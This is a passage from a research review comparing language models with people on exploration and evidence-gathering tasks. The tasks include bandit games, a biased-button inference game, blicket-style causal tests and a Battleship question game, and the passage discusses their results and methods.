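V is the difference between the machines' estimated averages, U is the difference between their uncertainties, and TU is their total uncertainty, √(σ₁² + σ₂²). The function Φ turns the sum into a probability. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ come from fitting the equation to the choices. A positive w₂ means the player favours the more uncertain machine, as UCB does. A positive w₃ means differences in payout matter less when total uncertainty is high, as in Thompson sampling. With w₃ = 1 and the other weights at zero, the equation gives the 33% from the example.

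These weights describe a pattern of choices, and a player can produce a UCB-like pattern without calculating any bonus.

### GPT-3 ignored the horizon

Binz and Schulz tested GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model at the time, on the horizon task. They measured regret, the reward lost compared with the best available choice. GPT-3's average regret was 2.72 points, lower than the 3.24 for people in an earlier study. With one free choice, GPT-3 did about as well as people. With six, it started with lower regret, but people improved more over the game and caught up.

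GPT-3's good scores did not come from adjusting its exploration to the horizon, the number of choices remaining. In games with unequal information, the fitted effect of a longer horizon on choosing the less-known machine was −0.15 (standard error 0.27), which is slightly in the wrong direction and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The estimate is imprecise, so a modest effect could have gone unnoticed. In games with equal information, GPT-3's choices did not become significantly noisier with a longer horizon.

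GPT-3 also strongly preferred the machine it had seen more often, even when there was no reason to. Binz and Schulz suggest that this comes partly from the model's training to predict the next word. If "machine J" has just appeared three times and "machine F" once, "J" is a likely continuation. People also repeat earlier choices in many settings, but in this task other processes seem to override the habit.

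Binz and Schulz attribute GPT-3's lack of directed exploration to how it learned. People learn by asking questions and acting on the world, while GPT-3 learned from text it did not choose. This explanation is plausible, but their experiment did not test it. A simpler possibility is that GPT-3 gave too little weight to one number in the prompt.

### Different prompts and temperatures

Loya and colleagues argued that these results depended too much on one prompt and one setting. They gave the task to three OpenAI models, text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and varied the prompt's wording and the temperature, which controls how much chance affects a model's choice of words. Binz and Schulz had run GPT-3 at temperature zero, where the model always produces its most likely answer.

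With one free choice, all three models had the lowest regret at temperature zero. With six free choices, higher temperatures led to worse first choices, but regret fell more steeply over the following rounds.

The prompt's wording mattered more than the temperature. Asking a model to reason step by step before choosing lowered its regret compared with the original prompt. Having it complete the sentence "Thinking step by step I choose Machine", which mentions reasoning but doesn't let the model reason before it chooses, raised regret. GPT-3.5 Turbo resembled people most closely with this sentence-completion prompt.

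Loya and colleagues concluded that models show a human-like trade-off between exploring and exploiting after simple changes to the prompt. Their evidence was that regret fell over the six rounds, as it does in people. But regret can fall without any attempt to explore, because a player who chooses erratically at first will sample both machines by chance, learn which is better and improve. The temperature was also the same in long and short games, so the extra randomness was not a response to having more choices left. Comparing first free choices in long and short games would have been a better test of directed exploration.

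When comparing prompts, they ran each model at the temperature that had produced the steepest fall in regret. This choice also favoured the conclusion, because it made the models more likely to appear to explore first and exploit later.

Loya and colleagues also tried giving GPT-3.5 Turbo explicit advice. It did better than people when they told it to compare the machines' average payouts and showed it how to do the calculation, but significantly worse than random choice when they told it to pick the machine that had appeared less often. A prompt can therefore easily change a model's strategy, and exploring for its own sake is a poor way to win points in this task.

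### High scores with little exploration

*CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024) gave the horizon task and six other psychology experiments to 35 models. The main text discusses seven well-known ones, including GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 1 and Claude 2. All seven except Google's text-bison scored higher than people on the horizon task. Yet none showed human-like directed exploration, and only LLaMA-2-70-chat showed much random exploration, more than people did.

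Models can score this well because the game does not reward exploration much. The forced choices already provide some information about both machines, and six free choices leave little time to benefit from more. In *S1CogBench*, Hou (2026) fitted a simple learning model to people's choices in the horizon task and had it play the game. It earned an average of 54.6 points per choice when its choices varied as much as people's did, and 56.0 when it always picked the machine it favoured. Choosing at random earned 50.0. A player who always chooses what looks best can therefore beat the average person, which makes the score a poor measure of exploration.

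Hou mainly studies a newer type of program that he calls a System One decision model. It picks from a list of options in a single step, without writing any text first. He tested five of these and three ordinary language models. One of the three, Minitaur, was trained on records of human choices in psychology experiments.

Hou gave eight models the histories of games played by six people and had the models predict each person's choices. On their first free choice, the people chose the less-known machine 10 percentage points more often when they had six choices instead of one. The models predicted changes of between −0.5 and 2.6 points, and the shortfall was statistically significant for all eight.

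Minitaur's failure is the most surprising, because it was trained on choices by other participants in the same experiment and predicted people's choices almost as well overall as a learning model that Hou had fitted to human data. It still missed most of the effect of the horizon. The sample was small, at six people, and Minitaur was predicting people's choices rather than making its own. But the result suggests that models can follow the payouts closely while making little use of how many choices remain.

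### What thinking adds

A model that answers in one step has little chance to work out how it could use new information. One that reasons first could take into account that F has paid out only once and that five more rounds will follow, and conclude that trying F is worth a small loss. Zhang and colleagues tested whether thinking has this effect. According to the journal version of their paper, they used both prompts that asked for reasoning and models with a built-in thinking mode.

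The two bandit tasks came from research on people. In one, each of two machines had a fixed average payout throughout a game. In the other, the payouts of four machines drifted over time, so a machine that had been poor could become the best without the player noticing. People in the second task received €270 plus a performance bonus of €30 to €50.

Zhang and colleagues fitted the choices with equations that include an uncertainty bonus. With two stable machines, thinking raised the bonus, and thinking models did about as much directed and random exploration as people. With four changing machines, even the thinking models did less directed exploration than people, although their regret was sometimes similar.

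The changing task is harder because knowledge goes out of date. A model can judge its uncertainty about stable machines by counting how often it has tried each one, but if the machines change, it also has to consider how long ago it last tried them. A machine it played ten times early in the game may now be more worth trying than one it has played twice in the last three rounds.

Hou also used a different kind of changing task, which can be easier. Two machines occasionally swap places, so the better one becomes the worse. A player will often notice the swap because the payouts from its current machine suddenly drop, and it can then switch without having explored at all. Success after such swaps is therefore little evidence that a model would keep checking machines it has stopped playing. Nox, one of the System One models, chose the new best machine 55% of the time in the first five rounds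 after a swap and 83% in rounds 15 to 19. Minitaur chose the same machine in all 800 rounds.

In July 2026, Xiong and colleagues reported a less favourable result for thinking. In ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, thinking improved the use of evidence but did not increase directed or random exploration.

Thinking could improve a model's score without making it seek information. A model that writes out its sums can work out that 39, 40 and 26 average 35, so it is less likely to choose the worse machine by mistake. But it may still choose without ever taking into account what it could learn from the less-known machine. Better arithmetic could even reduce apparent random exploration, because some of the model's earlier variability may have come from errors.

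Two other studies are consistent with this. *Active probabilistic reasoning in humans and LLMs* separates collecting evidence from drawing conclusions, and finds that extended reasoning helps models much more with drawing conclusions (see "Gathering evidence when it costs nothing"). In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, reasoning models searching for good biochemical candidates tended to avoid uncertain options even when they had written that they intended to explore, so a model's stated plan to explore is not enough to show that it does.

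### Why the results on thinking disagree

Part of the disagreement may come from researchers counting different behavior as directed exploration. The horizon task compares long games with short ones, so a preference for less-known machines cancels out if it is equally strong in both. An uncertainty bonus fitted to a single type of game can include that preference. Suppose thinking makes a model try both machines about equally often, however many choices are left. The fitted bonus could rise, while the horizon comparison would show no change. Both results would be correct, but only the horizon comparison would test whether the model explores more when exploration is more useful.

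The choice of models probably matters too. In *Semantic Bandits* (2026), models with about 8 billion parameters explored so little that the researchers replaced them with larger ones. But a Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters did about as well as one with 32 billion. The study also limited its open models to 150 tokens of reasoning, about a paragraph, while letting Google's Gemini think for as long as it needed. Two studies that compare "thinking" with "no thinking" can therefore allow their models very different amounts of reasoning.

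Larger models don't necessarily solve the problem, however. In *Failing to Explore*, JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) gave leading models of the time three tasks with a limited number of attempts. The models explored too little and often did much worse than simple rules that balance exploring and exploiting. Giving them more attempts helped only slightly. Splitting the same number of attempts between separate runs improved the results, perhaps because separate runs are less likely to settle on the same early success.

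The fitted equations are a more serious problem, especially for the changing task, where a negative estimate of the uncertainty bonus can't show, as it normally would, that a model avoids uncertain machines. Zhang and colleagues got negative estimates for every model in this task, but they also got one when they fitted the equation to choices by a pure UCB algorithm, which adds a bonus for uncertainty by design.

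One likely reason is that the algorithm and the equation measure uncertainty differently. The algorithm's bonus depends mainly on how often it has played a machine. If uncertainty in the equation also grows as information gets older, the two will differ on which machine is most uncertain. The same could happen with a language model that explores based on its own estimates of uncertainty, if those estimates differ from the equation's.

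Other fitted results have similar limits. In the biochemical study, there were so many more possible candidates than tests that total uncertainty hardly changed. The researchers therefore dropped the total uncertainty term from their equation, and they acknowledge that they can't guarantee their fit distinguishes Thompson sampling from UCB. Parameter values can also be confusing to compare across studies, because a higher noise value in Luo and colleagues' equation means choices are more random, while a higher value of the corresponding parameter, β, in Zhang and colleagues' equations means they are less random.

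The evidence that thinking can increase directed exploration is strongest for simple games with stable machines, and the effect does not hold for every model. The weak results in changing games are less informative, because the equation failed to detect exploration in an algorithm that was certainly exploring. To settle the matter, researchers could first check that their equation recovers the right answer from algorithms whose rules they know, then give the same models the horizon task with thinking switched on and off.

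### Is random exploration really random?

Another problem is that researchers measure random exploration indirectly, by fitting an equation to a player's choices and treating whatever it can't explain as noise. If people follow complicated but predictable strategies in long games, researchers using a simple equation could mistake those strategies for random exploration.

Luo and colleagues tested this by replacing the simple equation with neural networks, which can find much more complex patterns. If people's extra variability in long games were predictable, the networks should have picked up some of it and narrowed the gap between long and short games. The networks fitted the data better overall, but the gap remained. Without information about who was playing, they correctly predicted 81% of first free choices in short games and 73% in long ones, almost exactly the same as the simple equation.

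Including the participant's identity as an input raised the networks' accuracy but left a gap of 6 percentage points. Adding information from earlier games didn't remove the gap either. It also appeared in people's first game, so it did not arise only from practice. Within long games, choices generally became more predictable as fewer plays remained, as expected if people explore less when they have less time to benefit.

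Luo and colleagues conclude that random exploration is substantially random. Their networks did not have data on everything that might affect a choice, such as a passing thought or a shift in attention, so some hidden cause could still account for part of the variability. But the results make it much less likely that the effect is just a product of an overly simple equation. It is now more reasonable to interpret people's higher noise in long games as real variability.

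The same interpretation does not apply to language models. Binz and Schulz credited GPT-3 with a basic form of random exploration because payouts affected its choices without fully determining them. But they ran it at temperature zero, where the same prompt should always produce the same answer. Any variation in its choices that their equation didn't explain must have come from something else in the prompt, such as the order of the payouts or the letters on the machines. CogBench also used temperature zero, so LLaMA-2-70-chat's high score for random exploration can't mean that it made more random choices than a person.

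This is easier to check in models than in people. Luo and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people played identical games more than once, but their choices could still have depended on the games in between. A researcher can give a model the same game in a hundred separate conversations, at a temperature above zero and with no memory carried between them. If the model really explores at random when that is useful, its first free choice should vary more across repeats of the six-choice game than of the one-choice game.

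## Gathering evidence when it costs nothing: buttons, cards and an unfamiliar machine

A player who explores little in the slot-machine games may be unwilling to give up points, or may not realize which play would be most useful. If players can gather evidence without giving up points, the experiment mainly tests how well they choose evidence and draw conclusions from it.

In three studies from 2026, people and language models could gather evidence for free. They pressed buttons to find a biased one, opened information cards before making a decision, or tested objects on a machine to work out what switched it on.

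### Finding the biased button

Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) designed a game with four buttons for *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (an earlier version was titled *Active probabilistic reasoning in humans and LLMs*). Each press shows red or green. One button, picked at random, shows red 90% of the time, while the other three show red half the time. The player presses one button in each of 2 to 15 rounds, then names the biased button. A correct answer earns 100 points and a wrong one loses 100. Presses don't affect the score.

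The game hides up to three of the buttons in each round, so a player may have to pick the next best button instead of a favourite. This helps to show whether the player is following the evidence or just repeating an earlier choice.

The right way to learn from a press is Bayes' rule. At the start, each button has a 25% probability of being the biased one. Suppose the player presses A and sees red. For each button, multiply its probability by the chance of that result if it were the biased one:

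A: 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225

B, C and D: 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 each

These four numbers add up to 0.6, so dividing each by 0.6 makes them add up to 1 again. A's probability rises to 37.5%, and the others fall to 20.8% each. If A had shown green, its probability would have fallen to 6.25%, and the others would have risen to 31.25% each.

Now suppose the player has one more press and can choose any of the four buttons. Pressing A again gives a 44.2% chance of naming the right button at the end. Pressing B gives 37.5%, the same as not pressing anything, because even a red from B would only make B as likely as A to be the right button. The player would get some information from B (0.09 bits on average, against 0.13 for A), but it couldn't improve the final answer.

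The best policy in this game is to press whichever available button is most likely to be the biased one. Guiomar and colleagues confirmed this by calculating the best choice in every situation, working backwards from the last round. The policy is not always optimal if the bias is weaker or the game hides fewer buttons, but in the variations they checked, its success rate was within 0.23 percentage points of the best possible.

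Playing well here therefore differs from directed exploration. After A produces a red, the player knows less about B than about A, but pressing B is useless. A player who strongly prefers unfamiliar buttons would do worse than one who keeps pressing the button they most suspect.

Favouring a current belief can be the best way to test it, even though that policy may look like confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. *The adaptive nature of confirmation bias* (2026) describes a mathematical model in which the evidence that favours the current belief is also the most informative and leads to the fewest errors.

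### Sampling loss and inference loss

A player can fail at this game by pressing unhelpful buttons or by drawing the wrong conclusion from helpful ones. To separate the two, Guiomar and colleagues took the results each player had collected and calculated how often a perfect reasoner would have found the biased button from them. They then defined

sampling loss = best possible success rate − perfect reasoner's success rate with the player's evidence

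inference loss = perfect reasoner's success rate with the player's evidence − player's actual success rate

The two losses add up to the gap between the player's result and the best possible result. The best possible success rate averages 67.8% over all game lengths, rising from 41.7% with two presses to 83.4% with fifteen.

In a live competition, 46 people each played 100 games. They found the biased button about 61% of the time, with a sampling loss of 1.5 percentage points and an inference loss of 5.8. They chose their presses almost perfectly and made most of their mistakes when interpreting the results.

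Guiomar and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with little reasoning and with extended reasoning, in which the model writes much more before it answers. With extended reasoning, the models had an average sampling loss of 5.1 points and an average inference loss of 2.9, the opposite of the pattern in people. The best models matched people's overall success rate, but they interpreted evidence better than people did and chose it less well.

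Extended reasoning cut the models' inference loss by 10.9 points, from about 14, but their sampling loss by only 3.0, from about 8. The lower starting point explains part of the difference, but extended reasoning also removed a smaller share of the sampling loss, less than two fifths compared with nearly four fifths of the inference loss.

Every model in the study, with or without extended reasoning, had a higher sampling loss than people. The difference was statistically significant for all except Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning, which lost 2.8 points.

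A player can press buttons very carelessly without losing much more than the 5.1 points that models with extended reasoning lost on average. With little reasoning, GPT-5 pressed buttons almost without regard to the evidence, and its sampling loss was only 7.3 points. The 5.1-point average is closer to that than to the human loss of 1.5.

Because the range is so narrow, sampling loss is also a noisy measure for any single model. GPT-5's fell by 0.9 points with extended reasoning, which could easily be chance. Guiomar and colleagues therefore also scored each press directly, dividing the probability of the button the model pressed by the probability of the most likely button, so a perfect press scores 1. The eight models averaged 0.67 with little reasoning and 0.75 with extended reasoning. Their choice of evidence improved but remained well short of the best policy. People followed that policy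 more closely.

### Why thinking helps more with conclusions

With extended reasoning, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b wrote about 8,000 to 12,000 tokens in each sampling round, compared with 2,000 to 5,000 before its final answer. Lack of effort therefore does not explain why the models neglected sampling.

In one of its games, button C had shown red five times out of seven and A three times out of four. With little reasoning, the model recalled only that C had come up red twice and answered C. With extended reasoning, it listed all fifteen results, counted the reds for each button and correctly answered A, which had a probability of about 44% by Bayes' rule, compared with about 29% for C.

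This kind of bookkeeping helps with the final answer, because all the evidence is already in the prompt. Choosing a press also requires the model to consider possible results and whether they would change its answer. A model might instead test every button evenly, which sounds scientific but wastes presses in this game. Guiomar and colleagues did not test this explanation.

The models' rule-breaking explains little of the gap. The graphical interface prevented people from pressing hidden buttons, while models playing in text sometimes named one. When the researchers left out games with invalid presses, extended reasoning still reduced inference loss by 10.4 points and sampling loss by only 3.9. Training on human choices did not help. The Centaur models, Llama models trained on data from psychology experiments, found the biased button about as often as random guessing would.

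These results all come from one set of rules, with four buttons and a strong bias, and from models well behind today's best. But *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in a different game. It adapted a classic experiment in which a player sees three numbers, such as 2, 4 and 6, and has to work out the hidden rule they follow. The player proposes other sets of three and learns whether each one fits. The rule may be as simple as "any increasing numbers".

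Testing only examples that fit one's guess is a poor strategy here. Someone who guesses "even numbers going up by two" and tests 8, 10 and 12 will hear yes and learn little. Testing 1, 2 and 3, which doesn't fit the guess, would also get a yes and so show that the guess was wrong.

Thinking mode helped models find the rule without making them try more tests that didn't fit their guess. Qwen3-32B's success rate rose from 33% to 41%, even though it went from one such test for every two that fitted its guess to about one for every seven. Simple instructions to consider opposites or alternatives raised the models' average success rate from 42% to 56%, so at least some of the weakness in choosing evidence comes from a habit that a prompt can change.

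### Opening every card on offer

The button game fixes how many samples a player takes. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (November 2026), Chandramouli and Gernand instead let players decide how much to read. They mainly studied whether extra information makes decisions less sensitive to wording, such as "200 people are saved" versus "400 people will die".

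Each scenario puts something at risk, such as 600 people in a disease outbreak. The safe option saves a third for certain, and the risky option saves either everything or nothing. Before choosing, the player can open some of seven cards. Each card has a name, such as Cost, Timing or Worst case, and describes both options.

Six models, run without a thinking mode, could open up to two, three or four cards. They opened nearly all they could, averaging 2.00 cards when the limit was two, 2.98 to 3.00 when it was three, and 3.98 to 4.00 when it was four.

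The researchers also gave the task to 198 students, who made four decisions each and could open up to four cards every time. Their choices varied much more.

| Cards opened | First two scenarios | Last two scenarios | All decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 112 (28%) | 213 (54%) | 325 (41%) |
| 2 or 3 | 71 (18%) | 50 (13%) | 121 (15%) |
| 4 | 213 (54%) | 133 (34%) | 346 (44%) |

Students often opened either all the cards or hardly any, and they opened fewer as the survey went on. They may have been getting tired or bored. But the last two scenarios also covered different topics and described outcomes as losses, so we can't tell from the study which of these mattered.

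Students had two reasons to open fewer cards that didn't apply to the models, so the comparison doesn't show that the models were more curious. Each card takes a student time to read, and skipping it brings the end of the survey closer, while a model has no survey to finish. Students also read each card before deciding whether to open another, so they could stop once they had made up their minds, whereas models had to name all their cards before reading any.

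The models had no real way to open zero cards. Their prompt included the words "you may open fewer", but if a reply named no card, the researchers' program asked again for card names. This probably made little difference, because only 18 of 8,639 runs needed a second request of any kind. Models also almost never opened just one card, which they could have done without causing a second request.

More likely, models treated the limit as a target. The instructions in the prompt were to choose up to four cards and reply with only the card names, which sounds like a request for a list of four. Chandramouli and Gernand could test this by adding cards that obviously have nothing to do with the decision and seeing whether models open those too.

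The models were selective about which cards they opened. With a limit of two, GPT-4.1 opened Reliability in 92% of runs and Worst case in 89%, and almost never opened Cost, Timing or Side effects. Reliability and Worst case mostly repeat risks that the scenario has already described, while the cards it ignored contain new facts. The model could not have known this because it saw only the names, and judging by those, its choice was sensible.

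Reading more cards did not always make choices less dependent on whether the scenario described gains or losses. Without any cards, GPT-4o-mini chose the safe option 60 percentage points more often when the scenario described gains than when it described losses. The gap shrank to 36 points with two cards but grew to 66 with four. In most other models, the gap was smaller with four cards than with two, though this may be partly because most of the cards count against the risky option.

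These scenarios have no correct answer and no score, so nobody can calculate how much a card is worth, whereas a press in the button game has a definite value in expected points.

### Blickets and nexioms

In 2000, the psychologists Alison Gopnik and David Sobel introduced the blicket detector, a machine that switches on when someone puts certain objects, called "blickets", on it. The player has to work out which objects are blickets. Under an OR rule, any blicket switches the machine on, while under an AND rule, all the blickets must be on it together. Psychologists have used the machine for decades to study how children learn about causes. *Towards Understanding How Machines Can Learn Causal Overhypotheses* (2022) adapted a virtual version to compare machine-learning programs with children.

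In earlier experiments, preschool children readily inferred an AND rule when the evidence supported it, while adults tended to assume OR. But those adults had only watched demonstrations. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) asked whether adults would do better if they could choose their own tests. The researchers called the objects "nexioms" so that players would rely less on what they knew about blickets.

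Players had four objects and could test any combination, as often as they liked. There are 16 possible sets of nexioms and two rules, which makes 32 possible explanations, or 5 bits of uncertainty. A test that cuts the number of explanations from N to M has an information gain of log₂(N / M) bits.

The order of testing matters a lot. Suppose objects 1 and 2 are the nexioms, and the player begins by testing each object alone. Under an OR rule, objects 1 and 2 switch the machine on and the others don't, which leaves only one possible explanation. Under an AND rule, nothing happens in any of the four tests, and 13 of the 32 explanations remain. (These counts assume that a machine with no nexioms never switches on.)

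Starting with a pair is better. Either result rules out about half of the explanations, so the expected gain is almost 1 bit. Testing a single object first gives 0.86 bits on average, because the likelier result, no activation, leaves 23 explanations.

### Choosing tests and watching them

Samiei and colleagues divided 306 adults into three equal groups. Active explorers chose their own tests. Each passive observer watched one active explorer's tests and results. Passive proposers suggested their own tests but saw the results of an active explorer's tests instead.

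Under the AND rule, 69% of active explorers identified exactly the right objects, compared with 45% of observers and 12% of proposers. In the same order, 82%, 69% and 57% chose the right rule. Active explorers also did best under the OR rule, though the three groups' results were closer.

Observers saw the same evidence as the explorers they were paired with, so the explorers' advantage did not come from having more information. Explorers likely did better partly because they knew why they had chosen each test and what each result would mean for their current idea.

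The proposers' score of 12% is harder to explain. Guessing at random among the 16 possible sets would be right about 6% of the time, so 12% is low for people who had been thinking about the problem. Perhaps planning one test and then seeing the result of another confused them. If so, the study understates how much planning helps by itself.

The researchers also gave the task to six language models, with 24 trials for each rule. This table shows how often players found both the right objects and the right rule when they chose their own tests.

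| | AND rule | OR rule |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 34 of 51 (67%) | 48 of 51 (94%) |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 (92%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 15 of 24 (63%) | 23 of 24 (96%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 (42%) | 19 of 24 (79%) |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 8 of 24 (33%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 (25%) | 18 of 24 (75%) |
| DeepSeek Chat | 1 of 24 (4%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

Samiei and colleagues emphasize that models fall short of the top human explorers, whom they define as people who got everything right, so no model could have beaten them. GPT-5 did better than the average adult under both rules. When it succeeded under the AND rule, it used 10.4 tests on average, slightly fewer than the 11.2 of successful adults. The result is less certain than 24 trials would suggest, because the trials consist of six arrangements of nexioms, each repeated four times at temperature zero.

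Running more tests did not guarantee success. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved fewer than half of its AND trials, even though it averaged 13.8 tests in the ones it solved, more than any other model.

Samiei and colleagues also write that models do not consistently benefit from choosing their own tests, but they describe no comparison group of models that saw the evidence without choosing the tests.

An earlier paper, *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* (GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), includes that comparison. Several models received the same records of tests on eight objects. Some records came from GPT-4o's exploration and others from a program that always picked the test with the highest expected information gain. Under the AND rule, every model answered better with the program's tests, so poor choice of tests was part of the problem. Most models still made mistakes with the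 program's tests, so they also had trouble drawing conclusions from evidence.

GX-Chen and colleagues also found that the program needed about as many steps under the AND rule as under the OR rule, so the AND rule is no harder to discover for a player who chooses tests well. Some models sometimes ruled out explanations more slowly than a player acting at random. When the researchers had a model list many possible explanations and choose actions to eliminate as many of them as possible, it explored better and did as well under AND as under OR.

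Newer models may not need such help with the basic task. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (Alderete, Benthall and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 found both the blickets and the rule in every standard trial. The instructions made the task easier by naming the two possible rules in advance, whereas people in the nexiom study learned what the two possible rules were only after they had finished testing.

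### When to stop testing

In the nexiom task, players also decide when to stop testing, which might seem a better sign of curiosity than which tests they pick. Adults averaged 9.6 tests under the AND rule and 6.4 under the OR rule. We would expect this from people who want the answer and stop when they think they have it.

Children may behave differently. In data that GX-Chen and colleagues took from an earlier study, children explored about as much under either rule, while models explored less under OR. GX-Chen and colleagues describe the children's exploration as intrinsic, unbiased curiosity. Continuing to test after the answer is clear would fit that description, because more tests can't improve the answer. But the children may not have realized they had enough evidence, or may have enjoyed making the machine light up.

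A model that stops early is not necessarily incurious either. In a harder version of the blicket task, Alderete and colleagues secretly changed the rule after the machine had switched on a set number of times. Models sometimes answered immediately after the change, before any test could have revealed it. Stopping then is reasonable for a player with no reason to expect the rule to change, although one who liked testing for its own sake would have been more likely to notice.

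### What a price would add

None of these studies meets Wang and Hayden's first condition for curiosity, that the player give up reward for information. In the button game, the player has to press something every round, and no button carries a larger penalty than another. The cards and nexiom tests are optional, but using them does not reduce any score. Anyone who wants to be right has reason to gather useful evidence when there is no penalty, so even perfect sampling would not show that a model was curious. Poor sampling would not rule out curiosity either, since a curious player can look for the answer in the wrong place.

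The button game could easily be changed to deduct points for each press. If a right answer earns 100 points and a wrong one loses 100, each extra percentage point of success is worth 2 points. Going from two presses to three raises the best possible success rate from 41.7% to 48.5%, so the third press is worth 13.6 points. The ninth is worth 5.4 points and the tenth 4.8.

Suppose each press deducts 5 points, and players must choose the number of presses at the start. A perfect player who cares only about points would choose nine. Someone who chooses twelve either values the information itself or has miscalculated. Given the sampling losses above, miscalculation would be a serious possibility for a model.

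A cleaner test would wait until the player had given a final answer, then offer one more press that would deduct a few points. That press could not improve the score, just like the signal that arrives after a locked-in guess in the two-box game.

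## Asking questions under a limited budget: Battleship and Twenty Questions

In the experiments so far, researchers decided in advance what a player could find out. In a question game, players make up their own questions, so researchers can also see what they think of asking. Battleship and Twenty Questions both limit the number of questions, but players give up no reward by asking one, because unused questions are worth nothing.

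### Scoring a question

Researchers score a question by its expected information gain, the average number of bits of uncertainty that the answer removes. A player who has to identify one of 16 equally likely things starts with 4 bits of uncertainty. If eight of the things are animals, asking "Is it an animal?" leaves eight candidates, or 3 bits, whatever the answer. The question therefore gains 1 bit, the most that a yes-or-no question can gain.

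"Is it a penguin?" divides the candidates into one and fifteen. A yes settles the matter, but it comes only one time in 16. A no leaves 15 candidates, or 3.91 bits. The average uncertainty left is

1/16 × 0 + 15/16 × 3.91 = 3.66 bits

so the question gains only about 0.34 bits. A player who always splits the candidates evenly finds the answer in four questions. Naming one candidate at a time takes 8.4 questions on average and can take 15.

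### A Captain who asks and a Spotter who answers

Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2026), in *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, turned Battleship into a game for two partners. The Captain has to sink four hidden ships, each two to five squares long, on a board of 64 squares. On each turn, the Captain either fires at a square or asks the Spotter a question. The Spotter sees the whole board but can answer only yes or no, so the Captain can't just ask where all the ships are. The Captain has 40 shots and 15 questions.

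The game builds on earlier experiments in which people asked questions about a partly revealed board. Two papers from 2024 laid the groundwork for testing models. *Loose LIPS Sink Ships*, by the same group, used language models to translate Battleship questions into small programs so that a computer could score the questions. *Learning to Ask Informative Questions*, by Mazzaccara, Testoni and Bernardi, trained models to prefer questions with higher expected information gain.

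Forty-two people played in 21 pairs, swapping roles over six games. Grand and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-4o and Meta's small Llama 4 Scout play Captain on the same 18 boards. All three models are now well behind the leading ones. GPT-5 also played the Spotter, writing a short program to work out each answer. In a separate test on questions from the human games, GPT-5 answered 94% correctly this way, compared with 92.5% for human Spotters, so the models probably had slightly more reliable partners than people did.

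The main measure is a targeting score, which combines the share of shots that hit (precision) with the share of ship squares found (recall):

targeting score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A Captain who finds all 13 ship squares in 26 shots has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and a score of 0.67.

### What a question costs

Asking a question uses up one of the Captain's 15 questions but doesn't lower the score or pay. People earned a base payment of $8, plus 20 cents for each hit and minus 10 cents for each miss. The targeting score also counts only shots. A Captain who finishes with seven questions left therefore gets nothing for them, just as Kang and colleagues' students got nothing for leftover tokens.

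A Captain who cares only about the score should keep asking as long as a question might prevent a miss. It can make sense to save some questions for later, when they can build on what the shots have revealed, but any left unused at the end of the game are wasted.

People had reasons to ask fewer questions. Typing a question and waiting for a partner took time, and the base payment was the same however long the session lasted. They also had a reason to ask good questions, because the instructions made the bonus depend on "asking thoughtful questions".

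The models had no session to finish, but their prompt listed the remaining questions and shots and included an instruction to find the ships "as efficiently as possible". A model could take that as a reason to save questions, although the score doesn't reward saving them.

### How informative the questions were

Because Spotters make mistakes, Grand and colleagues assumed that 10% of answers are wrong, which lowers the gain from every question. If p is the probability that the true answer is yes and ε is the error rate, then

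expected information gain = H(ε + (1 − 2ε)p) − H(ε)

where H(x) is the entropy of an answer that is yes with probability x. With ε = 0.1, an even split gains 0.531 bits instead of 1, and the penguin question gains 0.14 instead of 0.34. The highest possible score in this version of Battleship is therefore 0.531 bits per question.

The table shows how people and models played without help. A redundant question has an expected gain of zero, such as one about a square the Captain has already uncovered. The last row shows a simple program that asks no questions and always fires at the square most likely to contain a ship.

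| Captain | Questions per game | Bits per question | Redundant questions | Targeting score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 8.2 | 0.351 | 2.8% | 0.615 |
| GPT-5 | 8.0 | 0.470 | 0.2% | 0.716 |
| GPT-4o | 14.1 | 0.296 | 14.6% | 0.450 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 14.9 | 0.242 | 18.5% | 0.367 |
| Program without questions | 0 | – | – | 0.614 |

GPT-5 asked better questions than people did, and the two weaker models asked worse ones. For scale, a question with a 32% chance of a yes yields about 0.47 bits of information, and one with a 12% chance yields about 0.24.

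The number of questions is a poor measure of how much information a Captain seeks. Scout asked nearly twice as many questions as GPT-5, but multiplying questions per game by bits per question gives almost the same total for both, about 3.6 bits for Scout and 3.8 for GPT-5. Scout tended to use up all its questions early in the game, while GPT-5 and people kept some for later.

Grand and colleagues take it as a sign of skill that people and GPT-5 asked fewer questions, since these players got more information from each one. That is a fair description of their questions, but players earn no credit for stopping at eight. Among the human pairs, those who asked more questions tended to score higher (a rank correlation of 0.68), though more motivated pairs may have both asked more and scored higher. GPT-5 left about seven free questions unused per game, so if anything it passed up useful information.

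The instructions also limit what we can conclude from good questions. When it was time to ask, the prompt included an instruction to choose the question that would "gain the most information possible". A high score shows that a model can follow this instruction well, which it could do without any interest in the ships.

### What the Bayesian strategies changed

Grand and colleagues then gave parts of the Captain's job to a program that applies Bayes' rule. The program keeps a large sample of possible boards. After each answer, it multiplies a board's weight by 0.9 if the board fits the answer and by 0.1 if it doesn't, since the Spotter might be wrong.

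The program can help with three decisions. To choose a question, it has the model suggest several and picks the one with the highest expected information gain. To choose a shot, it fires at the square that is most likely to hold a ship across the sampled boards. To decide between asking and firing, it looks one step ahead and asks a question if

0.95 × best chance of a hit after the answer > best chance of a hit now

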